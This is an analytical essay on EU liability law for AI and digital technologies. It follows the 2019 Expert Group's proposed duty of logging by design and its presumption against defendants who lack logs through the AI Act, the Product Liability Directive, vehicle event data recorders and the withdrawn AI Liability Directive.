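# Logging by design and the presumption against defendants who lack logs

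## The problem of proof and the 2019 proposal

Logging by design is a duty that a group of experts proposed for European law in November 2019. It would require producers of AI and other digital technologies to build in the means of making logs, which are automatic records of a system's operation, including its inputs, outputs, errors and the signals it sends to other machines. The experts also proposed a rule for cases where someone has suffered harm and a log would settle a disputed point, but there is no log or the defendant will not hand it over. The court should presume that the log would have proved the victim's point, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

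Logging by design and the presumption against defendants who lack logs both appear in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a set of 34 findings with explanations and short invented cases from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The AI Act now contains a similar logging duty. Versions of the presumption appeared in the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, and in the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

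### What a victim has to prove

To win compensation, a victim must usually prove that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates and that it was caused by something for which the defendant is legally responsible (causation). Under fault liability, she must also show that the defendant breached a duty of care. Under product liability, which applies however careful the producer was, she must instead show that the product was defective. Many countries also impose strict liability, which doesn't require fault, on those who operate certain dangerous things, such as cars. In those cases she need only show that the risk in question materialised, but this still requires evidence.

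The burden of proof determines which party loses on a point that neither side has proved, and it ordinarily lies with the victim. The required degree of certainty varies by country. Most civil law systems traditionally require near certainty or at least a high probability, while common law courts require a probability above 50 percent. Under either standard, the result is all or nothing. The Expert Group pointed out that a victim who fails to prove causation loses even if the defendant was plainly negligent.

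The experts compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound. If the wiring is bad, somebody can open the casing and see it. If the firmware (the software built into the device) is at fault, somebody has to analyse the code and how well it suits the hardware. The analysis is harder if the system has kept learning from data since its sale, and later updates, perhaps from a different company, make it harder again. Specialists who can do this work are expensive, and the victim must decide whether to pay them before she can tell how good her chances are. The best evidence of what happened may be a log on the defendant's server.

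Before 2019, courts already had ways to help victims prove their cases. In medical malpractice cases, they have tended to expect evidence from whichever party controls it, or should control it, and to presume against that party if it doesn't produce the evidence. The Expert Group thought that courts might treat log files the same way, including logs that nobody can properly read. Whether a victim would get this help depended on the country and the judge.

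A Florida lawsuit, though brought under American law, shows how important such a record can be. In April 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a young couple in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui (Washington Post, August 2025), reports that just after the crash the car sent Tesla's servers a file showing what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 they recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker, who found the file within minutes. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

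The jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and awarded $243 million, and Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict. The judge found insufficient evidence that the company had held the data back on purpose, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. Tesla's lawyer argued that the file showed the driver had ample time to brake, while the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him. The plaintiffs had waited more than five years to make that argument, and few victims could have gone to such lengths to get the file.

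### The experts and their remit

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for legislation on liability for robots and AI. In March 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in two formations, one for the existing Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies, the second of which wrote the report. Its sixteen members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and, with advice from technical specialists, tested existing law against cases such as automated cars, smart homes, drones and autonomous healthcare applications.

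The Commission had asked for recommendations only on non-contractual liability, not on the corresponding rules on safety and technical standards. A duty to fit products with recording equipment looks rather like a technical standard, but it is included in the findings because logs can help with proof.

None of this bound the Commission. The report, which the European Parliament (2020) dates to 21 November 2019, carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. On 9 January 2020 Dirk Staudenmayer, the head of the Commission's contract law unit, told a parliamentary committee that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission had no position yet, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing on the meeting by the industry group Eurosmart.

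### What producers would have to build

Finding 20 puts the duty to log on producers, but only for information typically needed to establish whether one of the technology's risks has materialised. Logging must also be appropriate and proportionate. The Expert Group listed the factors to weigh: the technical feasibility and cost of logging, whether the same information is available by other means, the kind and size of the risk the technology poses, and whether logging would harm other people's rights.

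Automated cars pass this test easily (Illustration 14). Traffic accidents are frequent and often severe. The cars are already expensive and sophisticated, so logging equipment should not add much to the price. Without logs, some of the events that matter, such as one car's failure to respond to a signal from another, would be almost impossible to reconstruct.

An AI-equipped doll for children fails this test (Illustration 15). The experts considered two risks. One was hidden advertising, in which the doll works brand names into its talk. A log that could prove this would have to include some of the child's conversations, and the damage to privacy would outweigh any benefit. The other risk was that a stranger might hack into the doll, for which the experts proposed better cybersecurity. This answer is less convincing, because a log would help to prove a break-in that cybersecurity had failed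 to prevent, and it could record who connected to the doll and when without recording anything the child said. The example does show that the case for a log depends on whether the log suits the risk, as well as on the size of the risk.

It is less clear who should weigh these factors. A producer needs to know before it sells a product whether the product has to log, and it cannot tell that from a list of factors. When the experts discussed the operator's claim against the producer, they mentioned two possible benchmarks, mandatory rules for the product and what similar products do.

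The group was firmer about the quality of the log, which no interested party should be able to manipulate. The victim, or whoever compensates her first, such as an insurer, should have access to it in a readable format. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by group member Devillier, mentions a test with automated cars that gave access to the data from the five minutes before an incident. This suggests that the useful part of a log may be small.

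Finding 21 requires logging to comply with other law, in particular data protection and trade secret law. The experts considered this obvious, but it leaves unclear how the presumption applies when a defendant has deleted a log because data protection law required it, or refuses to hand one over because it would reveal a trade secret. The victim is owed only "reasonable" access, so a court might protect a trade secret by, for instance, letting an independent expert read the log in her place. The findings do not settle whether a lawful deletion counts against the defendant.

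### When the log is missing or withheld

Finding 22 contains the rebuttable presumption, which applies when a log is missing, because the system never made one or somebody lost or deleted it, or when the defendant withholds it. The court then takes a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

The fact in question is whichever condition of liability the missing information would have been used to prove. This is causation if the log would have traced an injury to the machine's movements, or fault if it would have shown an operator ignoring warnings. In a claim against a producer, it may be the defect. The Expert Group clearly intended this breadth, since its separate findings on defect (15), causation (26) and fault (27) each allow finding 22 to apply alongside them.

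Finding 25 keeps the general rule that the victim must prove what caused her harm, and finding 22 makes an exception only for the point on which the log is missing. Even when the presumption applies, she must prove her injury and any other element that the log would not have clarified. Presumably she must also persuade the court that a log would have been relevant to the disputed point.

In the experts' main example (Illustration 16), two automated cars, A's and B's, collide and B is hurt. Such cars would normally exchange signals to settle which enters the lane first. B sues, and A refuses to hand over her car's log. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first and then went first itself. The presumption covers only that signal and that manoeuvre, though A's liability may well follow from it. A can still rebut it, for example with footage from a roadside camera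 or with the log she withheld.

B's car may also have a log of the signal it received. Under finding 28, the proposals apply correspondingly to technology on the victim's side. So if B's log is missing as well, A could presumably ask for a presumption against B when the court considers whether to reduce the compensation. The experts did not work this through, and two opposed presumptions about the same signal would roughly cancel each other out.

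In Illustration 17, the one change is that A's car never recorded that kind of data, so she is hiding nothing. She still faces the same presumption. If she has to pay B only because of that presumption, finding 23 lets her recover the money from the producer that left out the logging, either through her own claim or by taking over B's (subrogation). B can rely on the presumption without finding out why there is no log, and A bears the risk that the producer is insolvent or beyond reach. An operator who deletes or withholds a log that her car did make has no such claim, because the producer included the logging.

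B also does not have to show that anyone acted in bad faith. The judge in Florida had to consider whether Tesla's failure to produce the crash data was deliberate, a question that would not have arisen under finding 22.

The proposal is loosely worded. The executive summary uses the term "reversal of the burden of proof", whereas finding 22 sets out a rebuttable presumption. On any single point the two have much the same effect, because the defendant loses on that point unless she disproves it. The Expert Group also used the terms more or less interchangeably, and findings 15, 26 and 27 all refer to finding 22 as a reversal. This suggests that the experts wanted something stronger than prima facie evidence, which lets a court infer a missing link from ordinary experience. The defendant can defeat that inference by proving a genuine possibility that things went differently. But the summary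 leaves the scope of the reversal unclear, and someone who read only the summary might think that a defendant without logs has to disprove the whole claim.

The other, more important discrepancy is that Finding 22 applies to any absence of logged information, while the explanation beneath it refers to failure to comply with a duty to log and disclose. Under the finding's literal wording, a court would presume against the doll's producer for lack of a log that the experts had advised against making. The explanation avoids this absurdity and is surely the better guide to what the experts meant.

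One difficulty is that A in Illustration 17 faces the presumption even though the duty to equip her car with logging was the producer's. Either the producer's breach is enough to trigger the presumption, or A
 breached a duty to disclose data that she never had. The experts' explanation is closer to the second, since it describes A as unable to comply with the duty of disclosure.

### What a withheld log is worth

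A calculation that uses invented figures and leaves out legal costs shows how the presumption affects a defendant's incentives. Suppose B's loss is €100,000, the parties disagree only about the signal, and A's log would prove B right. Without the log, B has a 20 percent chance of proving her point by other means. If the presumption applies, A has a 10 percent chance of rebutting it without the log.

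| A's choice | Expected payment without the presumption | Expected payment with the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the log | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Withhold the log | €20,000 | €90,000 |

Without the presumption, A gains €80,000 by withholding the log. With it she gains €10,000, which might easily be less than the cost of fighting the case. Her gain now depends on how likely she is to disprove something true, rather than on how likely B is to fail. It never falls below zero, because at worst A pays what she already owed. Since the presumption adds no penalty, a court would need something further, such as an order for costs, to deter a defendant who is confident of explaining away a missing log.

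If the log would instead have cleared A, having it saves her €20,000 without the presumption and €90,000 with it, on the same odds. So an operator has good reason to want a car that logs and to preserve its logs. If the car cannot log, finding 23 shifts the cost to the producer, which has the same reason to fit the equipment. In countries where courts already hold missing logs against the party in charge of them, A would fare worse than the middle column shows, and the presumption would change less than the table implies.

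### Whether access to the log is enough

The table assumes that B can prove her case once she has the log. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) doubted this in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A defendant escapes the presumption by giving access to the data, but the victim will then need an engineer to find and interpret the part that concerns her accident. If the collision did €3,000 worth of damage to B's car and the engineer charges €5,000 (again invented figures), A can hand over everything with little risk. There may be many small claims like this, and if nobody brings them, the technology's producers and operators pass part of its costs on to its victims.

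Most of a decent reply is in the Expert Group's own text. The experts wanted the victim to have the data in a readable format, so a mass of encrypted sensor readings would hardly count as reasonable access. They also did not rely on logging alone. In deciding whether to ease the burden of proving causation under finding 26, a court should consider, among other factors, how intelligible the system's processes are and how comprehensible its data are. The explanation of that finding mentions data that only a specialist can interpret. Findings 15 and 27 go further and would reverse the burden of proving defect or fault where the victim would face disproportionate difficulties or costs.

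This answers the objection better for large claims than for small ones. Findings 15 and 27 help only a victim who has already proved that the technology caused her harm, and she may need the engineer to prove that. Finding 26 calls for a balancing exercise, and someone with a €3,000 claim cannot predict the result. Bertolini and Episcopo made a similar complaint about phrases such as "disproportionate difficulties or costs", which they expected courts to apply inconsistently. They also thought that national legislators would implement the guidance on causation in different ways. Finding 22 has a more definite trigger than these findings, but how courts will apply "reasonable access" is also somewhat unpredictable. A legislator could fix much of this by providing that access is reasonable only if the log comes with whatever the victim needs to read it.

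They also objected that easing the burden of proof one element at a time may not be enough, since a victim excused from proving a defect might still have to prove causation. This hardly matters in the collision, because the presumed fact about the signal is nearly enough to establish the claim. It matters more when the log would show what a system did but the parties dispute whether its design was defective.

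Bertolini and Episcopo preferred to change the substance of liability rather than keep adjusting the rules of evidence. The law could release the victim from proving defect and causation, and let the producer or operator contest both. Logs would still be useful under such a rule, perhaps more so, since defendants would need them to clear themselves and would bear the cost of interpreting them, which they can do more cheaply than anyone else. However, some defendants, unable to disprove causation, would have to pay for harm they did not cause. The Expert Group kept the general burden of proof on the victim to be fair to both sides; Bertolini and Episcopo replied that leaving an innocent victim with the loss is also unfair, as well as inefficient. They would have settled the question separately for each class of technology, as legislators have done for drones. In *Artificial Intelligence and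 Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) again favoured changing substantive law and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.

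## The duty to keep logs in EU product law

The closest counterpart to logging by design is in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act calls the producer of a system its provider and the operator its deployer. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for instance in recruitment, policing or border control (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are a product, or help keep one safe, and an outside body has to check that product under its own EU safety rules, as with some medical devices and lifts (Annex I).

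### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Most such systems must be able to record any events relevant to identifying dangerous situations or substantial modifications, to the producer's monitoring after sale, and to the operator's monitoring during use. The Act does not list specific events for these systems.

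Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a police database, have a minimum list of what their logs must record. The list covers when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. It does not include the input for searches that found no match. If the system failed to recognise a dangerous person who then hurt somebody, the required log might contain little more than the times of use and the name of the database.

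For every other system, the producer has to work out exactly which events to log, at least until technical standards specify them. A producer can look up in the Act whether it has to log at all, whereas Finding 20 would have left it unsure.

### Logs for monitoring and logs for proof

Recital 71 gives traceability, checking compliance with the Act, and monitoring as the reasons for keeping logs. It does not list compensation, whereas the logs in finding 20 were meant to show a court whether a risk had materialised. The two purposes overlap, since a log of a system entering a dangerous state will often record the accident too. But monitoring is largely about how a system performs over thousands of uses, so a producer might manage it with error codes and a sample of outputs, while a victim needs the record of the particular use that caused the harm.

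Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in scans. The software gives a patient's scan a score just below the level that triggers an alert, the radiologist sees no alert and sends her home, and the tumour grows. To prove that the software was defective or the radiologist careless, she would want the image as the software received it, the score, the alert level, the software version, and whatever appeared on the radiologist's screen. Article 12 doesn't list any of these. Her lawyer could argue that they are all relevant to monitoring, and might well win, but a producer whose software logged only faults and the number of alerts could plausibly argue that it had complied.

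The Expert Group also wanted logs that no interested party could manipulate, but Article 12 contains no such rule. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. However, the producer and the operator have the most reason to alter a log after an accident, and they are not third parties in this sense.

The Act does better at making logs intelligible. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the operator can collect, store and interpret them. This could reduce the cost of interpreting logs that worried Bertolini and Episcopo, if the victim can get the instructions as well as the log.

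### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires the producer to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator. If the scan software runs on the producer's servers, the producer probably has to keep the logs, and if it runs on the hospital's computers, the hospital probably does. Both must keep their logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

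Private individuals have no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. So if a high-risk product in somebody's home stores its log only on the device, the owner may delete it, and the producer doesn't have to keep a copy of a log it doesn't control.

Authorities can demand the logs that a producer controls (Article 21), but the Act gives victims no equivalent right.

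### Six months against three years

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives a victim three years to sue from the day she knows, or should reasonably know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a party who can be held liable. The European Parliament summarises the outer limit as ten years after the product is placed on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury is slow to emerge.

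| Record or claim | Period | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Logs under the AI Act | At least 6 months | Not specified; presumably when the system makes the log |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | 10 years | When the system reaches the market |
| Time to sue under the Product Liability Directive | 3 years | When the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and a liable party |
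| Outer limit under that directive | 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries | When the product reaches the market |

Suppose the scan software reaches the market in September 2028 and misses the patient's tumour in January 2029. The hospital may delete the log in July 2029 if no other rule requires it to keep the log for longer. In March 2030 another doctor finds the tumour. The patient then has until at least March 2033 to sue the producer, but the log could already have been gone for eight months when the tumour was found. Her medical file may still contain the scan and the radiologist's report, but not necessarily the software's score or version.

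Six months is only a minimum, and one could argue that an "appropriate" period for diagnostic software is several years, because its mistakes take that long to show. But neither article ties the period to the time limits for suing, and data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires the producer to keep the technical documentation for ten years. In 2035 the patient's expert might therefore be able to find out how the software was designed, but not what it did with her scan.

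A partial remedy would be a duty to preserve the relevant part of the log after an accident. Article 26(5) already requires the operator to report a serious incident as soon as it identifies one, so it would know when to act, and a few minutes of data, as in the test that Devillier described, should cost little to store. This would work for a car crash but not for the patient, because in January 2029 nobody knew an incident had occurred. Only a longer retention period would have saved her log.

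The comparison matters only for harm the directive covers, mainly death, injury, property damage and loss of data. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a high-risk system would have to sue under other law, which has its own time limits.

### When the duties start

None of these logging duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July 2026 the European Union published amendments to the Act in its Official Journal. The amendments postpone Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, without changing the articles' wording. According to the recitals, the postponement was due to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

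The revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). For almost a year under Annex III, and nearly twenty months under Annex I, producers of new products will therefore be subject to the new liability rules but have no duty under the AI Act to make those products log.

For some products the gap will last much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a producer that sells one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. A company that launches scan software in July 2028 could still be selling it in 2035 without any means of logging. It will probably want to update the software before then, though, and an update that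 changes the design significantly would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendments also stop the Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12 and 19 but need not reflect Article 26, so the operator of a factory robot may have no corresponding duty to keep its logs. The Machinery Regulation already requires some machines whose behaviour evolves to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The sole purpose of this rule is to let authorities check that the machine conforms.

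For medical devices and other Annex I products that remain directly under the Act, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19. It may do so only where the product's own rules protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. Whether it limits the logging duties will depend largely on whether it counts a victim's ability to prove her case as part of that protection.

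### General-purpose models and agents

Article 12 applies to AI systems, and a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is only a component of a system. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, which does not require their operation to be logged.

A system built on such a model must have logging if it is high-risk. A company that uses another firm's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants must equip the tool with logging. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs to comply. The Act usually doesn't require logging for an agent that shops for its user or writes and runs code, however much the agent does without supervision.

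The amendments add Annex XIV, a list of codes for describing which technologies a testing body is competent to assess. The list includes "Agentic AI" and systems based on general-purpose models, but the annex does not make any system high-risk.

Under finding 20, many agents would have a fair chance of falling within the duty. Adding logging to software costs little, and after a long series of automated steps there may be no other way to reconstruct what happened. The main objection would be privacy, which defeated logging for the talking doll, because an agent's logs may reveal much of its user's private life. The AI Act does not address this question for agents outside the high-risk categories.

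The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, generally supervises an AI system when the same company or group develops both the system and the model it is built on. In those cases, the Office has a new power to order the company to retain data needed to assess compliance, which might occasionally save a log from deletion. However, the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

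### Event data recorders in cars

Automated cars were the Expert Group's clearest case for logging, but Article 12 does not apply to them directly. Cars belong to a group of products whose own safety legislation is supposed to include equivalents of the Act's requirements eventually. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on the general safety of vehicles, already requires event data recorders, and since July 2024 the requirement has covered all new cars and vans.

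The recorder stores data from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. The data include the vehicle's speed, braking, position and tilt on the road, the state of its safety systems and some of the inputs to its accident-avoidance systems. UN Regulation No 160, which supplies the technical detail, requires two speed readings a second for the five seconds before impact. The period for recording the change in speed caused by the impact is at most a quarter of a second.

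In the Expert Group's two-car collision, the recorder in A's car could help B prove that A's car went first, since it would show whether the car was speeding up or braking in the last five seconds before the crash. It would not show who sent which signal, because the UN regulation does not require recorders to store messages between vehicles. The cars might also have exchanged signals before those five seconds began.

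Regulation 2019/2144 separately requires recorders designed for automated vehicles. Under UN Regulation No 157, cars with automated lane-keeping must record, among other things, when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help establish whether a person or the system was driving, but they do not give B the signal.

In some respects the ordinary recorder meets the Expert Group's standards better than Article 12 does. Drivers cannot switch it off, and its data must be protected against manipulation. But the data must be anonymised. The regulation provides for access only by national authorities, for accident research and analysis, and gives B no right to the data.

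### Whether these duties came from the 2019 report

Nothing in the legislation links these duties to the Expert Group's report. The report cannot have prompted the requirement for event data recorders, because the Commission proposed it in May 2018 and the group first met in June.

The AI Act came later, and its logging duty resembles finding 20, but neither Article 12 nor recital 71 mentions the report or liability. The Act's recitals do mention a different body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose ethics guidelines of April 2019 had already called for traceability. The Commission had the liability report when it drafted the Act and may have drawn on it, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that it did, because engineers and regulators had wanted machines to keep records long before 2019.

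## Withheld logs in the proposed AI Liability Directive

The Expert Group's influence is better documented in the Commission's liability proposals than in the AI Act. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (28 September 2022) covered claims based on fault. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission said the preparatory work began in 2018, when it set up the Expert Group, and listed the 2019 report as an input alongside three outside studies. It proposed the directive together with the revision of the Product Liability Directive, which has a parallel disclosure rule for claims about defective products.

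### What the Commission asked beforehand

The European Commission held a public consultation between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses. According to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), 94 came from EU citizens and 92 from companies and business associations, but only seven from consumer organisations and one from a trade union. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results are a better guide to interest groups' positions than to public opinion.

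Two of the questions were similar to the Expert Group's rule on withheld logs. Their wording appears in *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a completed questionnaire on the website of Finance Finland, which represents Finnish banks and insurers. One was whether defendants should have to disclose necessary technical information, with log data as the example. The other was whether courts should infer whatever the information was supposed to prove if a defendant refused to disclose it.

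| Measure | All respondents | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants must disclose technical information, such as log data | 67% for, 14% against | 33% for, 31% against |
| Courts draw the inference if the defendant refuses | 57% for, 33% against | 22% for, 63% against |
| Defendants bear the burden of proof on how an opaque system works | 63% for, 27% against | 24% for, 63% against |

Of 86 businesses, 54 opposed the inference, and the same number opposed shifting the burden of proof. The Commission gave business opposition as one reason for not reversing the burden, but it kept a version of the inference. The Finnish response accepted logging and disclosure duties only where necessary, on the ground that competitors might use disclosure for industrial espionage. It also acknowledged that logging could help victims link the damage to somebody's actions.

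None of these questions concerned a log that the system had never made or that somebody had deleted, and the proposal largely left out such logs too.

### From a court order to a presumption

Article 3 of the proposal was meant to give victims access to high-risk systems' logs, which the AI Act does not give them (recital 16). Courts could order disclosure only from producers and professional operators of these systems, because the Act would already require them to keep records and the Commission did not want to impose similar record-keeping on everyone else (recital 18). If A in the two-car collision was driving privately, a court could not use Article 3 to order her to hand over her car's log.

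A victim who had not yet sued could seek a court order for the evidence only after asking the producer or operator for it and being refused. She then had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she had already sued, she could also seek an order against someone other than the defendant, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.

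The court could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, which might be a small part of a log (recital 20). In one of the impact assessment's hypothetical cases, a cleaning robot hits a stroller, and the expert needs the robot's inputs, outputs and internal states from the few minutes before the accident. The court also had to consider trade secrets, and it could protect them by restricting who read the documents or attended the hearing. This was a more practical solution than the one in finding 21.

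Courts could also order the preservation of evidence, but only at the request of a "claimant", which the proposal defined as someone who had already brought a claim. A person still deciding whether to sue could ask for disclosure but apparently not for preservation. This seems backwards, because the AI Act allows some logs to be deleted after six months.

If the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was intended to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. The Commission preferred a presumption because other means of enforcement could delay the case and add to the victim's costs (recital 21). The presumption did not apply if the defendant refused the victim's own request (recital 17), or if someone other than the defendant disobeyed an order.

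### Logs that nobody made or kept

Article 3(5) applied only to evidence that the defendant had "at its disposal". If a log did not exist, the defendant could not disobey an order to disclose it. Finding 22, by contrast, had covered both missing and withheld logs.

| What happened to the log | Finding 22 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant refused the victim's request for it | Presumption | No presumption |
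| The defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose it | Presumption | Presumption of breach |
| The defendant deleted it despite a preservation order | Presumption | Presumption of breach |
| The defendant deleted it before any order | Presumption, though perhaps not if the deletion was lawful | No presumption |
| The system never made it, but should have | Presumption | No presumption |

The presumption in Article 3 was also narrower, covering only a breach of duty, whereas the one in finding 22 could also cover causation or a defect. The Commission's impact assessment had described something closer to finding 22, in which a court would presume the facts that the withheld information might have proved.

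This made having no log the safest option for a defendant whose log would incriminate it. In the earlier example of the two-car collision, a defendant that never made the log would expect to pay €20,000, while one that made an incriminating log and obeyed the order would pay €100,000.

The Commission's choice had some merit. Authorities could punish a failure to log under the AI Act, and under finding 22 an operator would sometimes have been held responsible for logging equipment that the producer left out. The proposal also allowed member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims (Article 1(4)), so courts that already held missing logs against defendants could have continued to do so. But fines do not help a victim prove her case, and in countries without such rules she would have had no remedy for the missing evidence.

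In its impact assessment, the Commission accepted that the information needed to prove a breach might not have been recorded, which could leave the victim unable to prove one. As a further remedy, it proposed making causation easier to prove.

### The presumption of causation

Even a proven breach may have had nothing to do with the accident. Article 4 therefore required a court to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, or failed to do, if three conditions were met:

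1. The victim had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The victim had proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

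The defendant could also rebut this presumption. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court thought it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link.

The Commission cited some national laws and the Expert Group's recommendations as sources for the idea of presuming causation from a breach of safety rules. For disclosure, it instead cited existing EU directives on competition damages and intellectual property. The Expert Group may therefore have had less influence on the disclosure rules, the part of the proposal closest to finding 22, than on the causation rules.

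For claims against producers of high-risk systems, Article 4(2) limited the presumption of causation to breaches of the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and corrective action. The list did not include record-keeping, so a victim who proved that a producer had unlawfully left out logging would have got no presumption from that breach.

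This omission fits the logic of Article 4. Failing to keep a log does not cause a robot to hit a stroller, and neither does its producer's failure to file a document, which was the Commission's example of an irrelevant breach. But the Expert Group had been concerned with proof, and Article 4 did not cover breaches that only made the cause harder to prove.

Good logs could even prevent the presumption from applying. Under Article 4(4), it did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Recital 27 mentions the AI Act's logging requirements as a possible source of that evidence. The Commission hoped the exception would encourage defendants to keep and disclose records. It probably would have, since a defendant without logs would have found the exception harder to use.

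The victim might have to pay an engineer to read the log, which was Bertolini and Episcopo's objection to the 2019 report. Because the proposal referred to "expertise", she could argue that expertise was not reasonably accessible if the engineer would cost more than her claim was worth.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a 58-year-old engineer applies for a job, and the employer's software rejects her application four minutes later without anyone reading it. The software comes with instructions for employers to remove dates of birth. She suspects this employer left them in, and the log would show whether it did. Such recruitment software is high-risk, and the employer is its operator.

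The applicant asks for the log and the employer refuses, so she sues. She shows the court that she met every requirement in the advertisement and that the employer interviewed only people under 40, some with weaker qualifications. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the employer to disclose the data used to assess her. When the employer ignores the order, the court must presume that the employer failed to follow the AI system's instructions for use, a breach that Article 4(3) lists for operators.

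She now needs Article 4. The duty to remove dates of birth is presumably meant to prevent age discrimination, so it protects against the damage she suffered. Her age is also reasonably likely to have affected the result. If the court accepts both points, it presumes that the employer's breach led to the rejection. She must still prove that the rejection caused her a loss that national law compensates. The employer can rebut the presumption, perhaps by running her application again without the date of birth and getting the same result.

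Her case would look much worse if the software had recorded only the final decision, or if the employer had lawfully deleted the log before she sued. The employer would then have nothing to disclose, and the court would not presume a breach. If only the software company had the log, the court could order the company to produce it, but the company's failure to comply would not count against the employer.

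The proposal would not have applied if a recruiter had looked at the software's score and then rejected the applicant. Recital 15 excluded damage from human decisions that merely took AI advice into account, on the theory that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is doubtful when the parties dispute what the advice was, as they might if the patient sued the radiologist over the tumour that the scan software missed.

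EU equality law already gives some help to an applicant who alleges age discrimination. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In 2012, in a case brought by the rejected job applicant Galina Meister, the EU's Court of Justice decided that an employer's refusal to give access to information may be one of those facts. The employer need not have disobeyed a court order. The proposal would have mattered more to an applicant rejected because the software misread her qualifications, if national law compensated her loss.

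### Objections from both sides

Some consumer organisations, citizens and NGOs had doubted during the consultation that access to technical information would help victims who could not understand it. In a study for the European Parliament, the law professor Philipp Hacker proposed going further than the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, he discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended a regulation covering software generally instead of a directive on AI. A regulation would apply directly in every country, reducing differences between national rules.

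Many businesses thought existing law was enough. So did Kosma Złotowski, who was responsible for the opinion of the Parliament's internal market committee and rejected the whole proposal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that the opinion called the directive "premature and unnecessary". It warned of litigation costs for small firms and criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical cases.

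The point about hypothetical cases was fair in 2022. The Commission had acknowledged that no court cases were available, because most of the systems it was worried about had not reached the market. But a shortage of judgments is weak evidence that victims can prove their claims, since people who expect to lose for lack of evidence tend not to sue.

National governments showed little interest, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The revised Product Liability Directive was already going to cover software, so some doubted that a second law was needed. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the Parliament, shared the concern about overlap but thought enough gaps remained to justify going ahead. In July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the governments an updated text, aligned with the final AI Act.

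### Withdrawal and the debate on revival

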